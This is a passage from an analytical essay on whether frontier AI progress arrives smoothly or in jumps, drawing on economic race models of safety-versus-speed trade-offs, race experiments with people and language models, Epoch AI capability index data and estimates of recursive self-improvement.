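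The two models therefore differ on whether progress becomes smoother as an economy develops. They also make different predictions about patents, because Kortum's model implies a constant flow of valuable ideas while Jones's implies a rising one. Jones finds that yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which supports his version. Kortum had left out patents by foreign inventors, which were growing quickly, reasoning that they mostly came from research done elsewhere. Patent counts also depend on how often inventors patent their ideas, so they are an imperfect test of the size of the underlying steps.

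Both models treat each attempt as an unrelated random draw. Cunningham's draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* describes when this is reasonable. A biologist looking for new species learns little from one find about where the next will be. In other fields, results are related, and one theory can reveal many of them together. Newtonian mechanics, for example, can be used to work out whether any bridge will be stable. Such a discovery may make many improvements possible at once, so progress would come in bursts even if many separate firms made the improvements.

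### Firms that release at different times

More firms can make improvements in the best product on the market smoother even when they don't speed up the underlying rate of progress. Suppose a technology improves by 15 points a year, every firm keeps up, and each firm releases a product once a year that includes all its progress so far. With one firm, the best product on the market improves by 15 points once a year. With four firms that release three months apart, it improves by 3.75 points every three months. The average speed is 15 points a year in both cases.

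Buyers also get a slightly better product on average. With a lone firm, the best product on the market is on average 7.5 points behind what the firm can make over the year, and 15 points behind just before a release. With four firms, the average gap is 1.9 points.

The number of firms matters here because each release bundles a year's work into one step, but the benefit depends on when the firms release. If all four launch their products at the same annual trade fair, the frontier again jumps by 15 points once a year. If their release dates are random but stay the same from year to year, the largest step averages 7.8 points, about twice the step size with evenly spaced releases.

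The firms must also be close together for their releases to make progress smoother. Suppose one of the four is half a year ahead of the others, so each of its products is 7.5 points better than the trend. The rival that releases three months later doesn't match it, and the next one only draws level. The last rival raises the frontier by 3.75 points, and then the leader's new product raises it by 11.25. If the leader is nine months ahead or more, only the leader raises the frontier, in yearly jumps of 15 points. A wider gap between the leader and the rest can therefore make progress look lumpier, even if every firm improves at the same speed and no firm leaves.

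### Measures that read zero until the last part works

Small steps can add up to a jump on some measures, as they did in the history of the atomic bomb. Suppose a machine needs ten new parts, and engineers work on all of them at once. Each part takes a year on average, with the same kind of random wait as in Loury's race. The ninth part is ready after 1.9 years on average, and the tenth takes another year. For the last third of the project, the machine has nine of its ten parts, but a measure of what it can do stays at zero until the tenth is ready, then jumps to its full value in a day.

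Extra firms get the machine finished sooner, but they don't make the jump smaller. If twice as many engineers doubled the hazard rate for every part, the machine would be ready in 1.5 years instead of 2.9, and the measure would still go from zero to its full value in one step. A count of finished parts would rise in ten steps in both cases.

Gradual improvement can have a similar effect when every part already works some of the time. If a task requires ten independent stages to succeed, its success rate is each stage's rate raised to the tenth power. Improving every stage from 50% to 60% raises the task's success rate from 0.1% to 0.6%, which few people would notice. The same ten-point gain from 90% to 100% raises it from 35% to 100%.

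This effect is milder in shorter chains. Scherer and colleagues cite research by Edwin Mansfield and his students on projects at 16 companies. On average, 57% of projects met their technical goals, the companies brought 65% of those to market, and 74% of those earned an acceptable return, so 27% of all projects succeeded financially. If every project had met its technical goals and the other rates had stayed the same, 48% would have succeeded financially. A laboratory breakthrough may therefore do little for sales until the later stages also improve.

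Total progress is lumpier when more uses share the same threshold. Suppose a material has 100 possible uses and its strength rises by one point a month. If the uses need strengths spread evenly from 51 to 150, one new use becomes possible each month for more than eight years. If they all need a strength of 100, they all become possible in the same month.

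## What do models built for the AI race say about the number of developers?

In the classic race models, a firm that hurries wastes money. In models of the race to build advanced AI, hurrying also raises the chance of a disaster that would ruin every competitor and perhaps everyone else. Each developer gets the whole benefit of its own haste but bears only part of the harm. In most of these models, adding competitors makes this imbalance worse, though the result depends on the assumed source of the danger.

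### Trading safety for speed

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

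A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If all *n* teams choose safety *s* and one of them cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, however many teams there are. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster, but only if the team would have won anyway, which happens 1/*n* of the time. The gain and the cost balance when

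*s* = µ / (*en*)

Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to be the winner, whose precautions are the only ones that matter.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. If everyone's capability is known, the strongest team wins, and it can afford more safety the further it is ahead of the runner-up. With more teams, the best two are usually closer together, so the leader takes more risk. These are the chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

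| What each team knows | Capability range (µ) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 2 | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 2 | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 2 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 10 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 10 | 10% | 22% |

When µ is 2, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as half the range of capability, so teams are tempted to drop them. When µ is 10, it gains only a tenth of the range. In this table, knowing more about capabilities never makes the race safer. Outside it, at low enmity, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

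Extra teams do harm in every row except the fifth, where they help. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others. Extra teams help only if skill matters far more than haste in developing the technology.

### More developers, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The prize goes to the first firm to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of an existential disaster. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

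The model also has a critical number of firms, above which they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose two firms are racing for a $10 billion prize, with a 60% chance of a disaster that would cost each of them $10 billion and leave no prize to win. If there is no disaster, each firm has an even chance of winning. A firm that races expects to lose $4 billion. If it quits while its rival carries on with the same risk, it expects to lose $6 billion. Both would be better off if neither raced.

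Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Dziuda says that with few firms, extra resources may improve safety because firms can pursue both speed and safety. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk of disaster in a concentrated industry.

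*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race numerically. Each laboratory devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between research on stronger models and serving customers. The race covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of every laboratory.

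Slower research leaves more time for safety work, so in most of Gan's calculations each month of delay lowers the total hazard. He calls the reduction that would persuade a laboratory to accept one more month its hurdle. With *N* laboratories, the hurdle is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *r* is the monthly interest rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value at the end of the race. A higher hurdle means faster research.

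Adding a laboratory raises the hurdle in two ways. In Gan's baseline, the industry's total hazard at any given research share stays the same as laboratories are added, so each one accounts for a smaller part of it and has less reason to slow down. Each laboratory also has more rivals to take the prize from. The prize's share of industry value falls as laboratories join, because each brings some value of its own, but the hurdle still rises overall.

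| Laboratories | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 3, under the best common limit for the industry | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for three racing laboratories are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The model then calculates how these figures change with the number of laboratories. If full-speed research carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common limit would lower that chance by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

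Gan keeps each laboratory's computing power constant, so a fourth laboratory raises the industry's total by a third. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the total constant. Both find that developers race harder when there are more of them, so the result doesn't depend on whether a new developer adds computing power.

The models differ more on whether one developer can get its rivals to slow down by slowing down itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm credibly commits to safety, its competitors slow down too, and that a cautious public project could have a similar effect. In Gan's example, if one of the three laboratories cuts research to 0.06%, the other two go only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the one from limiting all three. In his model, rivals may speed up in response to a small cut if the prize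 is small compared with the value they keep without it.

### When each developer adds its own danger

Gan's baseline implies that when a fourth laboratory opens, the other three become less dangerous at the same pace of research. He therefore also considers the case in which each laboratory's hazard stays the same however many others there are. Using his formulas and κ of 0.075, the hurdles are:

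| Laboratories | Total hazard fixed for the industry | Hazard fixed for each laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% a month | 7.5% a month |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 18.1% | 5.4% |

In the last column, laboratories race hardest when there are three of them. A one-month head start adds about 1.9 percentage points to a laboratory's chance of winning against one equal rival, but only 0.7 points against nine. The laboratory could lose its business in a catastrophe whether or not it wins the prize, so the small gain from hurrying justifies less risk when there are many rivals.

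In Gan's calculations for one to five laboratories, the total chance of catastrophe rises with each added laboratory, even where each one slows down. This is because more laboratories are creating hazard. Gan notes that this is a numerical result and may not hold in every case.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion about risk. In his model, players choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and the player more likely to win a contest, but a catastrophe follows if the loosest player passes an unknown danger point. A player with tighter restrictions than a rival's therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in any equilibrium where players don't choose at random, they all choose the same restrictions.

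When the players are level, one that makes its technology 1% more powerful raises its chance of winning in proportion to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 with two players, 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten. That player also bears all of the added risk of catastrophe, whereas Gan's baseline divides it among the players. Competitors are therefore most reckless when there are two of them, provided they value victory much less than they fear a catastrophe. A single developer would be safer than two or more.

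But the equilibrium depends only on the player that values victory most. If every player values victory at a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, Polborn's formula gives an incentive to loosen restrictions that is about a third lower with five players than with two. If one of the three newcomers instead values victory at a fifth of the loss, the incentive is 29% higher than with two players. In this model, more competitors make the race safer only if none of the new ones values victory much more than the existing players do.

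The effect of extra developers on risk therefore depends on whether the danger is divided among them, grows with each one, or comes only from the least careful. Technical similarity also matters. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are correlated, but that firms can also wait too long because they hope to learn from a rival's release.

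### Can rivals agree to slow down?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to "pace the frontier" so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them to. Their model has two firms, each of which can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A firm's profit rises steadily with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and there is no final prize. Safety advances at a constant rate slower than full speed, and both firms risk losing everything whenever the more capable one is ahead of safety.

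Suppose that a firm racing at full speed raises its own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, that safety advances at half of full speed, and that the hazard is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profit grows by an extra 5% a year, so they race if the hazard is below 5% a year. A leader that slows down alone gives up 10% a year in profit growth, so racing forever is not an equilibrium if the hazard is above 10%. Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to keep racing.

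AI companies often have stronger models in house than the ones they have released, and Fudenberg and Koh examine how this affects pacing. They assume that a new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys it after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly breaks a pacing agreement can then build a lead throughout the lag before its rival sees anything and starts racing too. In the same example, with profits discounted at 30% a year, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can last:

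| Hazard when capability is ahead of safety | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | No lag |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

An agreement can tolerate more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous, because a firm that cheats also exposes itself to disaster. But racing remains a possible outcome however long firms take to disclose their progress, so quick disclosure can make an agreement workable but doesn't guarantee one. The model has only two firms, so it can't show how much harder it would be for five to monitor one another.

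*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can't restart development once they stop. Developing the technology creates a hazard that ends when both firms have stopped, but they continue to profit from what they have built. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, they will push the frontier at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would if it always believed its rival was about to stop. A firm with that mistaken belief keeps advancing because it expects to gain a lead, even though its rival advances too.

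The main model has two firms, but Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper limit extends to more. Suppose firms divide a market of fixed size, each year's lead multiplies a firm's odds of winning a customer by 1.22, and the hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year. The limit is where the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from pulling ahead of equal rivals. That gain is 10% a year with two firms and 18% with ten, because a firm with a smaller market share has more customers left to win. The limit is therefore at 10 years with two firms and 18 with ten.

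| Firms | Latest date at which all stop | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 years | 39% |
| 3 | 13.3 years | 59% |
| 5 | 16 years | 72% |
| 10 | 18 years | 80% |

These are limits, and an actual race could stop sooner. With two firms, the lower limit in this example is 5.2 years, when the chance of disaster is 13%. Because the market is a fixed size, the firms would all do better if they all stopped on the first day.

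The limits also require firms to see each other stop and to trust that their rivals are rational. If news of a stop travels too slowly, or if firms have little trust that a rival would ever stop, they may race until disaster is certain. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped may wait for that news before stopping itself.

### People and language models in the same game

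*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* studied how people play a simple AI race. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired participants, who each chose in every round between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player further ahead at the end won a prize but risked a setback, and each of their Unsafe choices raised that risk. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

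In a version of this game with the same rules, a winner gets 100 points and a setback wipes out everything the winner has earned. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe split the prize and get 59 points each in total. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a Safe rival expects 109 points when the maximum risk is 10%, 49 when it is 60%, and 12 when it is 90%.

Even so, the participants chose Unsafe about as often at 60% as at 90%. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. Domingos and Han had registered hypotheses about both effects in advance, and the results supported neither.

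They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round onward. A participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just done so, other things equal. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was only just statistically significant, and not significant in an analysis that left out first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates imply that a lead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

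The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the idea that people copy a rival's haste than to the idea that losing makes them reckless. It doesn't test the shared danger in the models, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. It also doesn't test the effect of the number of competitors, because every race had two players.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave language models the same two-player game and extended it to groups of up to five. The players chose at the same time, and software, not the language models, calculated the results. Larger groups split each round's income among more players. When everyone chose Safe, each player earned 1 point a round in a group of two but lost 0.2 in a group of five. When everyone chose Unsafe, each earned 2 points in a group of two and 0.8 in a group of five. The prize stayed at 100 points.

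Pham and colleagues tested seven language models and found no general effect of adding competitors. In groups of three to five, the average rate of Unsafe choices didn't rise or fall steadily with group size, and the pattern varied by language model. Language models with similar overall rates could also respond very differently to a rival's choices or to being behind.

Before interpreting the choices, the researchers used 41 questions to check whether the language models understood the game. Some recalled the rules well but made mistakes about the state of the race or the expected payoffs. Describing the same game differently could also change their choices. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and don't treat the language models as substitutes for human participants. Neither study shows that people or AI systems take more risks because they have more rivals.

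### Progress without jumps

These models mostly fix the size of each step, so adding developers can change how soon the frontier reaches a given level but not whether it gets there gradually or in one leap. Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a single success. In Gan's model, capability rises along a smooth path that depends on how much computing power a laboratory uses, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms can advance at any speed up to a fixed maximum. In the experiments, a player moves either 1 step or 1.5.

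The same simplification affects what the models imply about risk. In Gan's model, part of the hazard comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and this part depends on how much capability the system gains. With the same safety knowledge, one advance of ten points is as dangerous as ten advances of one point. In practice, developers might learn something from each small advance that makes the next one safer, which a single large advance would not allow. If so, a change in the number of developers that made advances larger and less frequent would add risk even if average speed stayed the same.

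Developers in these models also can't choose between a reliable line of research and a long shot. They can take risks only by being less careful or moving faster, so the models leave out laggards who try an unusual approach and occasionally overtake the leader.

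## Is frontier AI progress lumpy, and do the conditions for smooth progress hold?

Models of the AI race can't show whether real progress is lumpy. Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that AI progress would be fairly smooth. Hanson reasoned from the history of innovation, and Christiano from what happens when many people try to build the same thing.

### Two arguments for smooth progress

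On Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that most of the value in innovation usually comes from many small advances, and that AI had followed this pattern so far. He proposed testing this with citations, reasoning that if larger advances attract more citations, a field with lumpier progress should have a few papers with an unusually large share. But a study in *Science* had found nearly the same distribution of citations in most fields, once each paper's count was divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson expected machine learning to have the same distribution, and said that a clear departure from it could change his mind.

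Hanson also saw that the test could fail if a paper's citations depended on its rank within the field instead of the size of its advance. If the best paper of the year always gets 1,000 citations and the tenth best gets 200, a field with one enormous advance looks the same as a field whose top ten papers are almost equally good. He thought this unlikely, but suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant. He also accepted that some innovations, such as nuclear weapons, had delivered much of their value in one lump.

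Patent data support Hanson's case for smooth progress less than citation data do, because a few inventions earn much of the money, as Scherer and colleagues found. His case is stronger for performance. In his interview with AI Impacts, he said that for the best locomotive in service at each date since about 1800, the largest jumps in performance make up a small fraction of the total improvement. He added that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works well, which spreads its effect over time.

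Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects sudden gains, offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample because it outplayed its predecessors without using accumulated human knowledge of Go. Hanson answered that one big lump, like one large earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how common such events are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that AlphaGo was a lump, but no more unusual than others in 70 years of computing.

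Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. The argument is more convincing when many people are trying. If a system that scores 100 is within reach and the best existing one scores 50, a crowded field should contain a team that can already reach 60 or 70 and would profit from doing so.

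The answer depends on how broadly one defines the field. When the Wright brothers flew in 1903, few people were working on powered aeroplanes, but many had worked on flight, including balloons and airships. The claim that crowded fields progress smoothly is hard to refute, because one can explain any sudden jump afterwards by saying that few people were working in that part of the field. Christiano's side can reply that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one and, in an important field, attracts money and people well before it overtakes. If so, outsiders should see the new approach coming, which can be tested.

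Even when a slightly worse version comes first, it may have little effect, just as a nuclear pile slightly short of a self-sustaining chain reaction produces almost no power.

### Seventeen changes of lead

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The median model led for about seven weeks.

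These counts are of models, and a company often breaks its own record. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. On the scores Epoch AI lists, six later models had set new records by June 2026, five from OpenAI and one from Google, raising the record by 11.3 points in total. The largest step, 3.4 points, came with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the average rise over the previous two years at about 14 points a year, so that step equaled about three months of progress at that rate.

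The same scores show how much each developer contributed to the smoothness. The table compares the actual record with what it would have been without some companies' models. The fourth column gives the number of equal-sized steps that would make progress just as smooth.

| Models counted | New records | Largest step | Equivalent equal steps | Best score, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 6 | 3.4 points | 4.6 | 161.3 |
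| OpenAI only | 5 | 4.2 points | 3.6 | 161.3 |
| All except OpenAI | 5 | 6.3 points | 3.4 | 161.0 |

Extra developers made the steps smaller without raising the frontier much by the end. Removing OpenAI's models from the published scores leaves the best score in June 2026 almost unchanged but nearly doubles the largest step. This calculation doesn't account for how OpenAI's absence would have affected its rivals, which would have had less to copy and might have worked more slowly or released their models at different times.

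Most of the steps are also smaller than the uncertainty in a single score. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 Pro is 158.4 to 170.3, so the exact order of the leading models is unreliable. The rise over the whole period is clearer, because the ranges for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro don't overlap. The rise has continued with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. Epoch AI gave it a score of 167, which keeps the average gain since GPT-5 at about 16 points a year.

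### A steady index and a sudden benchmark

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the player must work out what to do. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best score by a leading model at launch in March 2026 was 0.5%. The foundation scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in September.

All three scores come from comparable tests. On the same day, the foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's own software for managing the model's working memory, and it scored 99.9%. The 37-point difference reflects the software around the model, not progress over time.

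The index can rise steadily while a benchmark leaps, partly because the index averages many tests. If benchmarks take off at different times, the average hides the jumps, just as the economy in Kortum's model grows smoothly although each product improves in rare, large steps. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was also more regular than the percentages suggest. As ability rises, a test score tends to follow an S-shaped curve, climbing slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again near 100%. Measuring progress by the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, removes this effect.

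If we treat each score as a chance of success, the odds rose 86-fold in the roughly four months to late July, or about threefold a month. They then rose almost fourfold in six weeks, which is again nearly threefold a month. If the odds tripled every month, a score of 0.5% would rise to 1.5%, 4%, 12%, 29% and 55%. There are only three scores, so the regularity may be a coincidence, but they can be explained without a sudden breakthrough in September.

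These figures are compatible with Christiano's claim, since a model that scored 30% came before the one that scored 63%, though only six weeks before. Smooth progress can still leave little time to react. People who needed a system that could handle unfamiliar tasks would have found the models nearly useless in March and capable of most of the benchmark by September.

### How close are the rivals?

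A rival's releases make the frontier smoother only if the rival is close enough to the leader to set records. The next table lists each developer's best score on Epoch AI's index by June 2026 and converts the developer's distance from the leader into time, at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best score | Points behind | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | – | – |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | 0.3 | 1 week |
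| Google | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 months |
| Meta | 154.6 | 6.7 | 6 months |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 8.1 | 7 months |
| Z.ai | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 months |
| Moonshot | 151.4 | 9.9 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek | 149.7 | 11.6 | 10 months |
| xAI | 148.9 | 12.4 | 11 months |

Two companies were therefore level in the lead, and several others were half a year or more behind. The order can change quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic was 5.7 points behind and xAI only 2.9. Ten months later Anthropic had almost drawn level, while xAI had fallen much further back. Companies that are behind can evidently catch up, but the gap between the best and worst of the four leading American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google) had doubled.

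Developers look more evenly matched in user ratings. Stanford HAI's annual AI report (2026) cites ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where users vote between two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time. Users may not notice differences that appear only on hard tasks, which could explain why xAI ranked second on Arena but last in the table above.

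Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed models on average, with a gap of 8 points. At the long-run rate of progress, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the estimated delay depends on the method. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier in that time came from the United States.

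This condition favours smooth progress. Different measures agree that several developers are within a year of the leader, so the evidence for this is strong. But by June 2026 only two were close enough for an ordinary release to set a record.

### How alike are the rivals?

The successes and failures of close rivals may still be correlated. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, lists the ways an improvement can pass between AI developers: they watch one another, exchange scientific information, reuse software, recruit from the same pool of people, depend on shared infrastructure, and sometimes have access to the same models or tools.

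Cunningham's draft essay offers a reason for copying. If farmers can see how their neighbours plant but can't be sure how another method would turn out, it is rational to copy their neighbours.

Similarity between developers keeps the gaps between them small, because improvements spread, but it makes the industry's total progress less steady, because a chip shortage or the exhaustion of a popular method would slow everyone at once. The second effect could be large. By the formula for efforts with shared luck, the nine developers in the table would count as five independent ones if the correlation between them were 0.1, and as fewer than two if it were 0.5.

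The evidence here is weak. Burtsev lists the channels without measuring them, and Cunningham's essay contains no data on AI developers. All nine improved quickly, but independent teams could also have done so.

### How unequal is their computing power?

AI developers use most of their research computing for experiments, so a developer with more chips can try more ideas as well as train larger models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

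They also estimate that doubling the computing power used to train a model goes with a rise of about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index, and a tenfold increase with a rise of about 15. Fifteen points is about a year of progress, so a company with ten times its rivals' computing power should be about a year ahead if everything else is equal.

Models often differ in more than the computing used to train them. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI used 7.6 times as much computing to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. On the estimate above, Grok 4 should have scored 13 points higher than GPT-5, but it scored three points lower. Epoch AI labels its computing figures for both models speculative, and either could be far off. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched GPT-5 about eight months later with roughly a seventh of the computing. General progress in training methods over that time would explain only about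 a twofold reduction.

AI companies differ more in revenue than in scores. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue is an imperfect guide to computing power because investors fund much of AI companies' spending. Unequal resources are only moderate evidence for a few companies pulling ahead, since some poorer companies have stayed within months of the frontier.

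### Do large gains come from rare ideas or from scale?

Companies can add computing power gradually, whereas a rare idea may arrive at any time, so progress should be smoother if most of it comes from scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. At 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold increase in either, a 4.5-fold increase in computing adds 9.8 points a year and a threefold improvement in methods adds 7.1.

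The total of 16.9 points a year, almost 60% of it from scale, is close to the observed 14 to 16. The agreement may be partly accidental. The 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of computing, and the larger ones often also had better methods, so some of the gains attributed to scale may have come from ideas. Public data on the computing used since 2024 are also scarce.

Scale can even out progress from ideas as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent improvements in methods have helped large models more than small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula

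*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the methods, *T* is the computing used in training, and min means the smaller of the two. If *A* and *T* are both 100, capability is 10,000. A breakthrough that raises *A* to 1,000 changes nothing until the company gets more computing. If *T* then doubles each year, capability quadruples each year, and the breakthrough arrives in instalments. The companies with the most computing benefit first, so this mechanism makes steps smaller but may widen the gap between companies.

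Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the main recent example of an idea that caused a jump. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 129.3, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives 142.3 for o1, which OpenAI released in December. The 13-point difference is almost a year of progress at the usual rate. But OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September, so the frontier rose in smaller steps, and a rival overtook o1 after just over three months.

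This case also shows how hard it is to draw the boundary of a field. Language models were a crowded field in 2024, but few companies had trained a model to reason in this way. Christiano's argument failed briefly if the field is language models, and it never applied if the field is reasoning models. The evidence that scale makes progress smoother is moderate, and it doesn't rule out another idea with as large an effect as reasoning models had.

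### Do unreleased models hide a lead?

A public index records a model's progress only once outsiders can test the model. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. The released version scored 147.1 in Epoch AI's table, 4.8 points above o1. If the version announced in December was about as good, OpenAI's hidden lead was larger than any single public step in the following year's records.

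For much of that time, the public saw o1 leading narrowly and then losing the lead, although OpenAI had already built a better model. Secrecy can therefore make the public frontier look lumpier than the underlying research, and the race look closer than it is.

The usual size of hidden leads is unknown. The o3 case involves one company, which chose to announce its model early, and companies have little reason to publicise every unreleased model. Rivals may also have had unreleased models, in which case OpenAI's true lead was smaller than 4.8 points. Hidden leads would suggest larger steps and wider gaps, but the evidence is weak.

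### Can AI research let a leader pull away?

If AI systems can do AI research, a company with a better system may improve it faster and so extend its lead. Cunningham and colleagues break this feedback loop into three links: better methods make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better methods. Progress would keep accelerating on its own if a 1% improvement in methods led, after one pass through the loop, to a further improvement of more than 1%.

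By their rough numbers, a 1% improvement in methods adds 0.065 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's index. They also assume that 1% more research effort eventually improves methods by 1%, because both have been growing about threefold a year. The loop therefore needs each extra point to increase research effort by about 15%, since a 15% improvement in methods adds just under one point.

They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. In a company survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear, and a fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. On this estimate, a 1% improvement in methods leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. AI would speed up research substantially, but progress would not run away because each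 further gain would be smaller than the last.

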